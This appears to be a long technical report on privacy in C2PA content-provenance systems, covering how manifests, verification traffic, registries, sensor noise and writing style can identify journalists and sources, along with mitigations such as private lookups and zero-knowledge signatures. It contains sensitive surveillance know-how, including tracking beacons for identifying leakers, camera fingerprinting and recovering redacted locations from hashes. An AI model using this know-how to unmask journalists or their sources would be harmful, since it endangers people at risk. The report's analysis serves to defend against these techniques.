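The reporter's case is partly real. C2PA's table of harms cites existing laws that make journalists register their identity to work on social media, though extending that requirement to manifests is hypothetical. The same table notes that people have accidentally released location metadata before, which is the filmmaker's mistake with a different field.

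The evidence is strongest that times and places can identify someone without a name. WITNESS imagines a state that collects an activist photographer's manifests over months to map where he goes. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (2026) reports that Nicolas Baudoux, a journalist in Belgium, got two weeks of phone location records from an American data broker for free. The records were enough to identify people, including a colleague at his newspaper, L'Echo. Phones report their position far more often than a photographer publishes pictures, so manifests would give a sparser trail, although the pictures would also show what he was doing in each place.

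The hidden newsroom resembles a risk that Mohamed Badr Taddist, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL and the European Broadcasting Union, has studied in real publishing workflows. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems* (Taddist, 2025) shows how careless implementation in a newsroom can unintentionally disclose sensitive details. Field journalists may be in physical danger if their name, location or equipment becomes known. Such a disclosure could happen if a photographer assumes that the picture desk will remove sensitive metadata, but the desk's software preserves it and the website publishes the file as exported.

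A technician who tried C2PA on an election observation mission similarly warned the World Privacy Forum that the metadata can identify a particular smartphone and its owner. The linking experiment shows that the technique in the war crimes scenario works, but not that any state has used it. C2PA's list of harms includes nothing close to the case of the rejected verifier, which is more about who gets to judge content than what a manifest reveals.

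### Whether a state could require names

According to WITNESS, a government could require journalists by law to register with a national authority before their content may carry verified credentials, without any change to the C2PA specification. Verification software couldn't distinguish these compulsory credentials from voluntary ones.

The claim is consistent with how the standard works. CAWG's specification accepts government identity documents as a source of verified names, and C2PA lets anyone define new kinds of assertion, so the state could put the registration number in a file's metadata. It also needs platforms to recognize its authority. IPTC's *Preserving Media Provenance Metadata with C2PA* (2025), a presentation by the news industry's standards body, quotes the passage of version 2.0 that introduced C2PA's default trust list alongside the lists that each validator configures.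 A country therefore wouldn't need C2PA's permission to tell its platforms to trust only credentials from its own registry.

Moving names out of the core standard in 2024 means a state can no longer rely on every compliant file having a place for the maker's name. It has to demand the extra assertion explicitly, but a government already writing a law can do that by adding one sentence.

C2PA had reached much the same conclusion in its own assessment. It warns that states may misuse the system for surveillance, "including via legislative approaches", and rates the abuse of C2PA to force journalists to identify themselves as moderately likely. WITNESS thinks the more immediate danger may be a well-meaning regulator that requires C2PA credentials to fight deepfakes without realizing what else the products put in them.

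### Opt-in and redaction

C2PA addresses most of these risks by giving creators a choice. Among its mitigations, C2PA (2024) notes that the standard is voluntary, that no workflow requires sensitive information, and that since version 2.0 the assertions C2PA controls cannot include explicit personal data. Its guidance asks software makers to let creators opt in, show them the information before signing it, and obtain their consent.

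A preview in the export window would probably have saved the filmmaker, since she would have had a fair chance of noticing her own name beside the clip. C2PA can recommend a preview but, as the World Privacy Forum notes, has no power to regulate how companies build their products. It may have gained some leverage since. C2PA (2025) describes a conformance programme that now decides which certificate authorities join its trust list, and companies want their products to show up as trusted. C2PA could make safe defaults a condition of trusted status. However, the requirements it describes there are for issuing certificates, and CAWG's identity assertions have a separate trust model.

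Using C2PA is also hardly voluntary for someone whose distributors insist on it. C2PA's table lists this harm as "forced association", where creators have to take part to sell their work or to rank well on social media. The filmmaker needs to be able to give her distributors a record of how she made a film while leaving her name out of a particular clip, and software could easily offer that narrower choice. WITNESS (2026) asked for something similar in its comments on European rules, arguing that provenance systems should include data about users only if strictly necessary, and then as little as possible.

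Redaction is meant for information already in the file. In a worked example from Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.83.0*, the documentation for a software library, a program opens the signed picture, finds the address of the assertion with the GPS coordinates, and writes an "update manifest" that removes this assertion from the earlier manifest. The new claim declares the removal, so a verifier doesn't mistake the gap for tampering. If the same assertion also contained the camera model, the editor can put the model into a new assertion without the coordinates. The new assertion carries the newsroom's signature rather than the camera's, so it is slightly weaker evidence.

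Redaction works well for removing a location the newsroom knows about from a file it hasn't yet shared, but less well after the file has been shared. C2PA warns that redacted information may still be accessible if a repository holds an earlier manifest and someone can look it up using the picture's watermark or fingerprint. Designers added this lookup to recover credentials that social media sites strip out, but it recovers redacted ones just as well. C2PA's guidance recommends letting creators delete their manifests from repositories, but this depends on the repository's operator. Editing actions and certificates can't be redacted, so a picture with no coordinates or name can still be linked to the photographer's other work.

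A cautious newsroom can delete the whole manifest instead. One large content delivery network already discards any existing credentials when a customer turns the feature off, according to the World Privacy Forum. Deletion protects the source better than redaction does, as long as no copy survives elsewhere, but it leaves the published picture without signed evidence. C2PA tells viewers that missing credentials are no reason to distrust a file. It evidently doubts that they will listen, because it rates the risk that people will discredit such files "high" on all five of its scales, including likelihood and the effect on vulnerable groups. A photographer who has good reason to hide is also likely to face officials who call her footage fake.

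Neither remedy offers much protection against a legal mandate. A platform that must demand credentials would refuse a file without any. Redacting the name would not help either, because the manifest usually still shows the kind of assertion removed. The specification presents this as an advantage, since it lets people and machines "apply rules to determine if the removal was acceptable". In a country that requires journalists to identify themselves, the government would write those rules, and the platform's software could reject the file as soon as the photographer uploaded it.

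## What checking a file reveals about the checker

Checking a file's manifest can expose the person who received the file, just as the manifest itself can expose the person who made it. Suppose an official leaks a video of a closed ministry meeting to a newspaper. The reporter wants to know whether the video is genuine before she calls the ministry for comment. If the ministry finds out before then that she has it, officials can start looking for her source sooner.

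### Uploading the video

The quickest way to check a file is to upload it to a website. The reporter's browser sends the whole video, and the site's server reads the manifest, checks the signature and returns a summary. Golaszewski and colleagues, mostly at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), looked at what such services receive. According to McCollum, they receive the full media file, all its provenance metadata, the user's IP address and the exact time of the check.

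When a newspaper uploads a video to a site that checks files, the site's operator can see the IP address it came from. An IP address identifies an internet connection, not a person, but a large newspaper often has addresses registered in its own name. If the video arrives from one of these at 2:05 p.m. on Tuesday, the operator could infer that the newspaper had it by then. The operator may also keep a copy. If the newspaper later blurs a face and deletes the manifest (the attached record of the file's origin and edits) before publishing, the operator's copy still has the unblurred face and the manifest.

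Some sites run the check inside the visitor's browser, so the file never leaves her machine. In *C2PA Content Credential Photo Forensics*, Wagner describes adding this kind of C2PA support to Forensically, his photo analysis tool. A visitor can't easily tell such a site from one that uploads her file.

### Checking on her own machine

If the reporter uses a program on her own computer, the video stays there. The program can recompute the hash and check the signature without an internet connection, as long as it already has a list of trusted certificates. If the computer is online, the program may still contact other computers.

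McCollum reports that the UMBC team saw local checks send a background request to a server every minute during an active session. If the requests start at 2:05 and stop at 2:52, the server's operator can tell that someone at the newspaper spent about 47 minutes on a check, even if the requests contain nothing about the file. McCollum doesn't name the software or describe the contents of the requests, so the finding doesn't show that the operator could tell which video the reporter had open, or that other programs send similar requests.

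Golaszewski and colleagues examined version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, version 0.1 of the conformance programme and a selection of validators (programs that check manifests). They also made a formal model of the core protocols. Their abstract and a short white paper are mainly about forgery and don't cover verification traffic, so the traffic findings here come from McCollum's account of the study.

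The docs.rs documentation for *c2pa 0.80.3*, an open-source C2PA library, lists three reasons why reading a file locally may trigger a network request, and a settings page from the Content Authenticity Initiative gives the default settings.

| Reason for the request | Likely recipient | What it can reveal besides the IP address and time | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manifest is stored on a remote server | Server named in the file | Which file, or which copy of it | On |
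| The program checks whether the issuer has revoked the certificate | The issuer | Which certificate, and so perhaps which camera | Off |
| The manifest has a CAWG identity assertion | The service that vouched for the name | Possibly whose identity it is | On |

### Revoked certificates

An issuer revokes a certificate when, for example, someone has stolen or misused its key. C2PA allows only one way to check for revocation online, which is to send the issuer a query about that certificate. If each camera has its own certificate, the issuer learns that someone at the newspaper is examining a file from a particular camera. C2PA made the query optional because of this privacy problem.

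A validator that skips the revocation query can accept forgeries. Adam Horshack showed that he could get a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid.

They point out that a revocation list would be much more private. The issuer publishes the serial numbers of all revoked certificates, and each verifier downloads the whole list and searches it locally. The issuer then knows that the newspaper fetched the list, but not which certificate it was checking. C2PA expressly forbids these lists, which seems inconsistent with citing privacy as a reason to make the query optional.

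In its implementation guidance, C2PA strongly recommends that the signer's software fetch proof of the certificate's status when it signs a file, and attach that proof to the file. The reporter's program then doesn't need to request the status. But the signer's device has to contact a server instead, and WITNESS, in a passage that Techdirt quotes, warns that such requests can leave a record of the device, its location and the time. A thief might also have had the key already, because the proof shows only that the issuer hadn't revoked the certificate by the time of signing.

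### Remote manifests as tracking beacons

To keep a file small, its maker can store the manifest on a server and put only the web address in the file. A program that opens the file fetches the manifest from that address, and the server can log the request. Wagner warns that remote manifests can therefore act as beacons that track whoever views the metadata. Marketing e-mails track readers in a similar way, by loading an invisible image from the sender's server when someone opens the message.

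The maker of the file chooses the manifest address, so every copy can have a different one. Suppose the ministry already suspects a leak and gives the video to twenty officials, ending the address in each copy with a different number from 1 to 20. When the reporter checks the video, her program requests number 7. The ministry now knows whose copy leaked and, from the IP address, which newspaper has it. This works even if the manifest is invalid, because the program sends the request before it has a signature to check.

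An upload site would only partly protect her. If the site's server fetched the manifest, the ministry would see that server's address instead of the newspaper's, but it would still see a request for number 7.

An earlier version of the open-source library, documented in docs.rs' *c2pa 0.32.1*, fetched a remote manifest only if it found none inside the file or next to it. That spares people a remote request when they check ordinary pictures with embedded credentials. It doesn't help the reporter, because the ministry can leave the embedded manifest out.

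C2PA anticipated a similar attack, which tracks viewers through a single assertion that a manifest keeps on a remote server. In its table of harms, C2PA rates the severity of this tracking "moderate" and its likelihood "high". To mitigate it, C2PA says its specifications favour embedded assertions wherever possible and avoid fetching remote ones during normal playback. This protects someone who watches a clip on a news site better than someone who investigates it.

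### Looking up a watermark or fingerprint

If the video passed through a messaging app before it reached the reporter, the manifest may be gone. She can still try to recover it from a registry, such as one of C2PA's manifest repositories, by using the video's watermark or fingerprint. C2PA's guidance describes three kinds of lookup:

- She sends the file, and the registry extracts the watermark or fingerprint.
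- She sends a link, and the registry downloads the file from there.
- Her own program extracts the watermark or fingerprint, and she sends only that.

The guidance mentions the third option, sending only a fingerprint, as a way to reduce the privacy risk, and it does mean the registry never receives the video. But a fingerprint hides a file only from people who have nothing to compare it with. If the registry has a matching record, its operator can open the record the reporter receives and see what she is checking. If it has none, the operator can still keep the fingerprint. Once the video becomes public, the operator can compute its fingerprint, search the old logs, and find out who had it a week earlier.

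C2PA says no central repository exists, so a reporter's program may have to query several, and every operator it contacts learns of her interest in the file. The lookup interface also supports logins, which would tie a query to an account. In one of C2PA's examples, a consortium of news providers runs the repository, so the reporter's competitors might be able to see what she is working on.

*Semantic Non-Assembly* (2026) proposes a registry that protects the photographer but leaves the checker exposed. The checker hashes a picture locally and sends the hash to the registry. She learns whether a registered device authenticated the picture, but not which device. However, the registry receives her query directly, including the hash.

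WITNESS argues that at scale, logs of these requests would show who reads what, and that the C2PA specifications offer no consent mechanism or opt-out. C2PA's non-binding guidance does recommend telling people before their software queries a repository, for example through an opt-in. C2PA rates the risk that someone will use repositories to track dissidents or demand sensitive information from them as "high" in severity but "low-moderate" in likelihood.

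### What the remedies hide and cost

For a file with an embedded manifest, the best protection is a local check with no network access, because nothing leaves the machine. Developers can already build this. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Configuring SDK settings with Context* has a sample configuration that turns off both remote manifests and revocation queries. Wagner has blocked remote manifests in Forensically, both in the library's settings and with a browser rule that limits which servers the page may contact, so a mistake in one wouldn't expose his users.

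Most people never see these settings, though, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2paConfig interface* shows that the browser library also fetches remote manifests unless a developer turns this off. A safer default would be to show the reporter the address and ask before contacting it. She can already prevent this contact by running the check on a computer with no internet connection, but she would miss recent revocations and any manifest stored elsewhere. Her program should report a blocked manifest as "not fetched" so that she doesn't take it for a missing one. Running the check in a browser also uses some bandwidth, as the largest part of the library Wagner used is 5.4 megabytes.

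If a watermark's detection key is secret, a journalist cannot check a video for it locally unless the provider gives her the key. Otherwise, she has to send the video to whoever holds the key. She could use a relay such as Tor to hide her newspaper's IP address, but the provider would still receive the video. One attraction of watermarks that anyone can detect is that they avoid this disclosure.

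If the provider deletes uploads and logs quickly, a later hack or court order will expose less. Quick deletion doesn't limit what the provider's staff can see during the check, and outsiders can't easily confirm it happened. It also removes evidence of abuse, such as a user submitting thousands of slightly altered images to learn how to remove the watermark. California law limits what some detection tools may keep, so short retention there doesn't depend entirely on the provider's goodwill.

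Registry lookups need a different remedy, because a registry can't answer a query without receiving one. One option is to make the query vague. Suppose a registry holds a billion records under random-looking watermark identifiers. The reporter sends only the first 20 bits of her file's identifier, the registry returns every record whose identifier starts with those bits, and her program picks out the right one. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible beginnings, so she gets roughly 950 records. The query doesn't show the operator which record she wanted, but the operator may be able to guess if one is a video from a ministry and the rest are holiday pictures.

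Private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique, removes even that clue. A simple version uses two servers with identical copies of the registry:

1. The reporter's program tosses a coin for every record to choose a random set, and sends the first server that set.
2. It sends the second server the same set with one change. If the record she wants was in the set, the program takes it out, and otherwise puts it in.
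3. Each server combines all the records in its set with XOR, an operation in which two identical records cancel out, and returns the result.
4. The program combines the two results. Every record that was in both sets cancels out, which leaves the one she wanted.

Each server sees only a random set, which on its own contains no information about her choice. If the two operators compare sets, they can identify the record immediately, so she has to trust them not to. Each query also requires a lot of data transfer and computation. With ten million records, she sends each server a list of ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, and each server has to read about five million records to answer. Other versions need only one server but require more computation.

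Neither method is part of the three lookups in C2PA's guidance. Either should be easier to add for watermarks, which contain an exact identifier, than for fingerprints, where the program has to search for similar records.

A private search wouldn't be enough by itself. In C2PA's interface, a search returns only the identifiers of matching manifests, and the program then downloads the manifest in a separate request. Unless that download is also private, the operator can see which manifest the reporter found.

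## Proving that a file is genuine without identifying its signer

A private lookup can protect the reporter who checks a video, but the file may still identify the person who signed it. Suppose a photographer documents abuses by a government that punishes people for doing so. She wants readers to know that she works for a news agency such as Reuters, without revealing which of its photographers she is. The agency would also rather not be able to identify her, because a court could then order it to reveal her name. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (March 2026) uses this case to compare four ways of signing. Its author, Paquin, works on cryptography at Microsoft Research and has helped write the C2PA standard.

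A news agency could sign the pictures itself. IPTC keeps a list of Verified News Publishers, each of which may use its certificate to sign only for the organization the certificate names. But if the agency keeps the camera's manifest in the file, it publishes the photographer's certificate along with the picture. If it removes the manifest, readers have to take the agency's word that a camera took the picture.

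C2PA accepts only X.509 certificates, the kind that websites use, for signing a manifest. Each certificate contains a serial number and a public key, so its issuer can always recognize it.

### Four ways to sign

With a self-signed certificate, the photographer creates a key pair, vouches for her own public key, and signs every picture with the private key. Verifiers get the certificate from somewhere they already trust, such as her website, and learn that one person or group holds the key used to sign all the pictures. The current standard allows this, and it would suit an artist like Banksy, who wants people to recognize his work without learning his name. It doesn't help the photographer show that she works for the agency, because anyone can make such a certificate.

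With one-use certificates, a photographer's camera creates a new key pair for every picture and gets a certificate for each. If her agency issues the certificates, they also prove that she is a member. Verifiers can't link two pictures by their keys, but the agency can record which certificates it gave her. The current standard also allows this, although in an earlier draft, *C2PA Signer Privacy*, Paquin warns that managing so many keys would be hard in practice. The EU's digital identity wallet similarly uses batches of one-time credentials. In a slide presentation on the wallet, Lehmann calls this "expensive and cumbersome" and notes that it doesn't stop an issuer and a website from linking their records of a user.

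BBS signatures can hide her from the agency as well:

1. The agency signs a list of facts about her, such as her employer, role and country, and gives her the signed credential.
2. For each picture, her software disguises the agency's signature with fresh random numbers and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the signature is real.
3. She chooses which facts to reveal, perhaps only her employer. The software ties the proof to the picture's hash, so nobody can move it to another picture.
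4. A verifier checks the proof with the agency's public key.

*BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2025) explains that each proof reveals only the facts the holder chooses to disclose. The agency knows whom it gave credentials to, but can't tell which of them made a proof. C2PA doesn't support BBS signatures for manifests. The photographer could put the proof in an identity assertion, but the manifest would still need an ordinary signature, and its certificate could identify her.

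In Paquin's remaining option, the camera signs the picture with an ordinary certificate, and a program then makes an anonymous version that replaces the signature and certificate with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the picture hasn't changed, that the certificate was valid at the time of conversion, and that a trusted authority issued it, but it hides the certificate's serial number, public key and validity dates. To prove that she belongs to the agency, the photographer would use a certificate from the agency's own authority, since the proof can reveal who issued it. She would have to convert the picture before sending it, because anyone with the original can still read her certificate.

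| Design | What the verifier learns about the signer | What the issuer can learn | Does C2PA support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-signed certificate | Which files share a key | No outside issuer | Yes |
| One-use certificates | Who issued the certificate | Which certificate it gave to whom | Yes |
| BBS signatures | The facts the signer discloses | No more than the verifier | No |
| Proof over an ordinary certificate | The issuing authority, or a group it belongs to | No more than the verifier | Signing yes, anonymous version no |

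Paquin has built prototypes of both the BBS design and the proof over an ordinary certificate. The BBS prototype uses a toy credential from a demonstration issuer. The certificate proof looks easier to deploy because cameras and issuers could keep working as they do now, but every verifier would need new software to read the anonymous files.

Like a shared certificate, both designs hide the photographer only among the people who could have made the same proof. That group may include only the agency's three photographers in the country.

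Photographers sometimes want their photos to be linkable. The security blog Shostack + Friends gives the example of a journalist who may want the public to see her news photos as a set, but without the family photos she took on the same camera. Kalos and Bernstein's proposal addresses a related need by letting a particular verifier recognize a returning user.

### How a Pixel 10 signs a photo

Google adopted one-use certificates for its Pixel 10 phones, which attach Content Credentials to every JPEG photo from the built-in camera app. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, describe the system, which works roughly as follows:

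1. When the phone starts, its hardware establishes a chain of trust that extends to the operating system.
2. The phone's security chip, the Titan M2, creates a key pair and stores the private key.
3. The phone sends the public key to Google's certificate authority with a hardware attestation. This signed evidence shows that the key came from the chip of a genuine phone, which app requested it, and how recently the phone received security updates.
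4. The authority checks the attestation and issues a certificate, without asking for a user account.
5. The key signs one photo and is never used again.

Certificates expire, so the phone also records a trusted time to show that it signed the photo while the certificate was valid. Most devices have to contact a server for this, but the Pixel signs the time on the phone, using a clock in secure hardware that is separate from the one the user can change. This clock synchronizes when the phone is online and keeps running offline as long as the phone stays on.

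Lynch and Hanna say that users needn't fear that "another person or Google" could use the credentials to link their images to them or to one another. The claim holds for someone who compares the signing certificates of two photos, because each photo is signed with a different key. *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes a rival camera design that signs with a key unique to the device and may add a frame counter, so a verifier could tell which photos came from one camera and perhaps in what order. Lynch and Hanna don't say whether the key that signs the offline time in Google's design also changes with each photo. If that key stayed the same, it would link the photos.

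The claim about Google itself is weaker. Its authority receives every certificate request along with an IP address, though Google promises not to log such information. A phone that can sign offline must presumably get certificates in advance, and if it requests several at once, the authority can link them. Paquin cites the Pixel as an example of a design that doesn't prevent the issuer from recognizing and tracing each certificate. Google could start logging this information without any visible change to the photos, so users depend on its promise, whereas a BBS signature would protect them even if the issuer logged everything.

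### Camera details and editing habits

Using a new certificate for each photo does not protect the signer's privacy if the manifest also identifies the camera. In *C2PA Investigations*, Bray (2025) shows data from the manifest of a photo he had edited, including the camera body's serial number. The manifest also listed his adjustments in Adobe Lightroom, a photo editor, including his exact exposure setting.

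The tool versions and editing sequences that Golaszewski and colleagues compared can link photos with separate certificates, even without a serial number. The rarer those details are, the more they narrow the search. Suppose one user in 20 has a particular version of an app, and one in 5,000 edits in a particular sequence. If the two are unrelated, one user in 100,000 matches both, or about 100 people out of ten million. McCollum gives no error rate for the UMBC result, which therefore shows that linking is possible but not how reliable it is on a large collection.

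Paquin's proof hides the certificate but not the editing record, so the photographer would need further proofs to hide the record. The Pixel 10 Pro does make one sensitive detail, the GPS coordinates, easy to remove. It stores them in a part of the file that the signature doesn't protect, so a user can delete them without invalidating the signature, but someone else can also change them. Golaszewski and colleagues put a false location into a Pixel photo, and a C2PA-certified validator displayed it without detecting the change.

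### Sensor noise

The picture can also identify the camera with no manifest at all. Tiny manufacturing flaws make each pixel of a sensor slightly too sensitive or not sensitive enough. This pattern, which researchers call photo response non-uniformity (PRNU), stays the same from one photo to the next. To estimate it, an investigator takes several photos from one camera, smooths each to get a clean version D, and subtracts D from the original to get the noise R. The estimate for each pixel is

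K = Σ(R × D) / Σ(D²)

where the sums run over the photos. The investigator then measures how strongly the noise in an anonymous photo matches K. For someone trying to identify the photographer, the pictures on her public social media account might supply the samples.

Modern phones make this harder, because they process photos heavily and leave similar artifacts in pictures from every phone of the same model. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) found patterns in several Galaxy models that produce false matches between different phones.

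The camera's own pattern seems to survive underneath. Loison, Bammey and colleagues (*A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones*, 2026) tested 30 recent phones, using 20 photos from each to estimate the pattern and 20 to test it. They took each test photo's match score for a candidate phone and subtracted the photo's average score for the other phones with the same model and software, which cancels much of what the phones share. They set the threshold so that 5% of comparisons with the wrong phone would count as matches.

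| Phone | Correct matches, standard score | Correct matches, adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 10 Pro XL | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Pixel 10 Pro | 50.8% | 60.0% |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra, three software versions | 30.0–51.7% | 44.0–70.0% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.1 | 11.2% | 93.8% |

A phone that uses a new certificate for every photo still leaves a usable trace in the pixels, but the trace isn't yet reliable enough to convict anyone. Loison and colleagues had at most six phones in each group, assumed that the right one was among them, and call a 5% error rate too high for forensic work. With 200 suspects who own the same model, that rate would produce about ten false matches. The method might still be useful to a secret police force that already suspects four photographers.

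The photographer could try to remove the noise, but that would invalidate the camera's signature.

### Writing style

A signed document or a long photo caption can identify its author by its writing style. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell who wrote a single text without web access, writing samples or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so the model can't have memorized the answers.

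Accuracy depends heavily on how much the author has published. Fable 5.2 found the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, but 69% of those by people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. Another model, Opus 5.5, identified fewer than 2% of texts by authors it reported no knowledge of. The journalist Kelsey Piper describes a similar experience in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. An earlier Claude model named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft, but failed to identify friends of hers who had little writing online under their own names. For one of them, it guessed two other people from the same chat group.

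A model's reported confidence makes its guesses about authorship more dangerous for well-known writers. When Fable 5.2 reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time, so someone trying to identify an author could ignore the less confident guesses.

Rewriting a text can make its author somewhat harder to identify. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model profile an author's style from a few samples and then rewrite the text to suppress it. This lowered a standard measure of attribution accuracy by 60–70% on blogs and reviews. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) use a model's reasoning about the author to decide what to rewrite. But Desai and colleagues found that paraphrasing protects authors only partly, because the subject matter still gives clues. An author who uses an online chatbot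 to rewrite a draft also shares it with the chatbot's provider.

Khan and colleagues warn that word choice can also identify speakers from a transcript, even after software has disguised their voices. A whistleblower can reword a statement before signing it, but rewording a signed recording would break the signature.

### Revoking a camera nobody can recognize

If a thief steals an ordinary camera's key, the issuer can revoke the camera's certificate. A Pixel uses a different certificate for each photo, so revoking one withdraws trust from only that photo. To stop the phone from signing more, Google has to refuse it new certificates, which requires recognizing the phone when it requests them.

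Google (2022) explains that manufacturers used to install a private attestation key in each Android phone. Since Android 13, they have instead had to record a public key from each phone at the factory, and the phone later downloads short-lived attestation certificates. If Google learns that a phone is compromised, it can stop renewing that phone's certificates. Its signing authority can also refuse certificates to every phone that lacks a particular security update, without singling out individual phones.

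Neither step affects photos the phone has already signed or unexpired certificates it still holds. To revoke the phone's certificates, Google would need a record of which ones it received, and Google's privacy promise depends on not having that record.

With BBS signatures and anonymized certificates, the signer could prove that her credential hasn't been revoked without showing which one it is. *ShadowPath* (2026), a paper on private status checks, describes a scheme of this kind by Babel and Sedlmeir. Each credential contains a secret revocation number. The issuer publishes the status of all the numbers in a tree of hashes, and the signer proves that her number leads to a valid entry without revealing the number or the path through the tree. She needs up-to-date data for this proof, and downloading only her own entry would reveal which entry is hers, much like the reporter's lookup in a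 registry.

Another design in the same comparison, zkRevoke, has verifiers download a list of tokens that grows with the number of revoked credentials. The signer doesn't have to keep up with changes to the list, but in the basic version, proofs from the same period can be linked to each other. This could be a serious problem for a photographer who sends thirty pictures of one protest.

*PRETTINESS* (2026), a system for managing personal credentials, gives each credential two revocation tokens, one for the issuer and one for the user. If soldiers took the photographer's camera at a checkpoint, such a system would let her revoke the credential herself without the agency knowing.

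All of these methods work only if someone knows which credential to revoke. Suppose a fake picture appears with a valid proof that a member of the agency signed it. The agency knows that one of its members is dishonest or has lost a key, but it can't tell from the proof which one. It could cancel everyone's credentials and issue new ones, but the culprit would get one too. To expel only the culprit, the agency would need something like a group signature, which lets a designated authority reveal the signer. That authority could also be forced to name an honest photographer.

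## Proving one fact from a hidden provenance record

An anonymous signature does little to protect the photographer if the manifest still contains the location of the flat she filmed from. If she redacts the location, readers can no longer check the caption against it, and captions are often wrong. In *VerITAS*, a paper on proofs for edited photos, Datta, Chen and Boneh cite a BBC programme that showed a Russian military parade rehearsal as footage of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The photographer also loses some of her best evidence against anyone who claims her picture is a fake taken somewhere else.

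Readers rarely need the exact position, though. To check a caption, it may be enough to know that she was in the city. Awan and Collomosse (2026), in *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, propose removing the value from the manifest and leaving a proof of one fact about it. Whoever holds the original file, such as the photographer or her newsroom, does four things:

1. Read the value V, here the coordinates, from the manifest the camera signed.
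2. Generate a zero-knowledge proof that V has some property P, such as lying within 10 km of the town hall.
3. Redact the assertion. Its hash stays in the camera's signed claim.
4. Attach the proof as a new assertion in an update manifest.

In the formal definition, a soft redaction consists of three items, written (C, θ, π):

- C = commit(V, r) is a commitment, a short value computed from V and a random number r. It hides V, and nobody can later pass it off as a commitment to a different value.
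- θ holds the public details of the property, here the town hall's coordinates and the 10 km radius.
- π is a proof that some V and r exist for which C = commit(V, r) and P(V; θ) is true.

C2PA has no standard assertion type for such proofs, so the prototype stores them in a custom one.

### Checking a distance without the coordinates

Suppose the photographer stood 3 km from the town hall. The usual formula for distance on a globe starts from

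a = sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²(Δλ/2)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the two latitudes, and Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude. Two points are within R of each other exactly when a is no larger than sin²(R/2E), where E is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. For a 10 km radius, the limit is 6.2 × 10⁻⁷. Her position gives 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, so she passes. The proof shows that a is below the limit without revealing a or her coordinates.

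Proof systems of this kind work by adding and multiplying whole numbers, which makes sines and cosines expensive. Awan and Collomosse replace them with Chebyshev polynomials, sums of powers that closely follow a curve over a limited range. A higher degree is more accurate but takes more work. They tested 20,000 random pairs of points, and 99% of the errors were below these values:

| Method | City (50 km) | Region (300 km) | Country (1,500 km) | Continent (8,000 km) |
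|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat-map formula | 0.2 m | 51 m | 7.8 km | 3,173 km |
| Degree 3 | 1.4 km | 8.1 km | 44 km | 405 km |
| Degree 5 | 36 m | 214 m | 1.1 km | 7.6 km |
| Degree 7 | 0.1 m | 0.8 m | 6.8 m | 62 m |

They chose degree 5 as the best compromise. A proof took 0.64 seconds to make and 0.22 seconds to check on a high-end laptop, and it takes up 768 bytes, much smaller than a photo. For the photographer's city, though, the flat-map formula would be simpler and more accurate. It treats the Earth as locally flat and fails only over long distances.

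Groth16, a common proof system, gave smaller and faster proofs in the researchers' tests, but it needs a new setup ceremony for every property. If the participants in a ceremony keep its secret random values instead of destroying them, they can forge proofs. The researchers adopted PLONK, which needs only one ceremony for all properties up to a certain size.

### Whether the proof is about this photo

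A proof about hidden coordinates is useful only if the camera signed those coordinates. Awan and Collomosse say the retained hash provides this link, but in their definition π refers only to the commitment C, not to the hash. A dishonest editor could therefore make up coordinates near the town hall, commit to them, and produce a valid proof that they lie within 10 km of it.

To prevent this, the proof would also have to show that the committed value is part of an assertion with the retained hash. The prototype doesn't seem to check this. The paper itemizes the 279 constraints, or equations that a prover must satisfy, in a small version of its face-matching test. All of them are for the distance comparison and its inputs, and none checks a commitment or a hash. The location test has only 334 constraints, whereas checking SHA-256, a hash commonly used in C2PA, typically takes tens of thousands.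 The 0.64 seconds therefore probably covers only the distance test, and a complete proof could take much longer to make. It should still be small and quick to check, because the size and checking time of a PLONK proof grow little with the number of constraints.

Without that link, the proof adds little to a signed statement from the newsroom that the picture comes from the city, because readers have to trust the newsroom either way.

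A proof that isn't tied to a particular picture can also be reused for another. *Context-Binding Gaps in Stateful Zero-Knowledge Proximity Proofs* (Ootani, 2026) studies an app that unlocks content when users prove they are near a place. If the proof doesn't identify the item being unlocked, a proof made for one item also unlocks any other at the same location. Ootani's remedy is to include the item's identity in the proof's public inputs, which added no measurable proving time. For photographs, the retained hash could serve as that identity.

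The hash can leak the location. A circle with a 10 km radius contains about 314 million one-metre squares. An attacker who knows everything else in the assertion can hash each possible position and compare the result with the hash in the claim. At ten million hashes a second, that takes about half a minute. C2PA lets software prevent this by adding a salt, 16 or 32 random bytes that go into the hash, but the salt is optional. The specification also lets software redact an assertion either by deleting all of it, including the salt, or by keeping the labelled container and replacing only the contents. The second method seems to leave the salt readable, because it is stored beside the label, and the attacker could then test each position as before.

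Even a complete proof wouldn't show that the photographer was in the city. If someone feeds a camera false GPS signals, the camera signs false coordinates, and a proof about them will still be valid. Under C2PA's specification, the signer also vouches only for assertions listed as "created", not for those listed as "gathered", which came from elsewhere, such as a person typing them in. A verifier would have to know which list the hidden location was on. In a Pixel 10 Pro photo, the signature doesn't cover the coordinates at all.

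### How three wide circles can find a building

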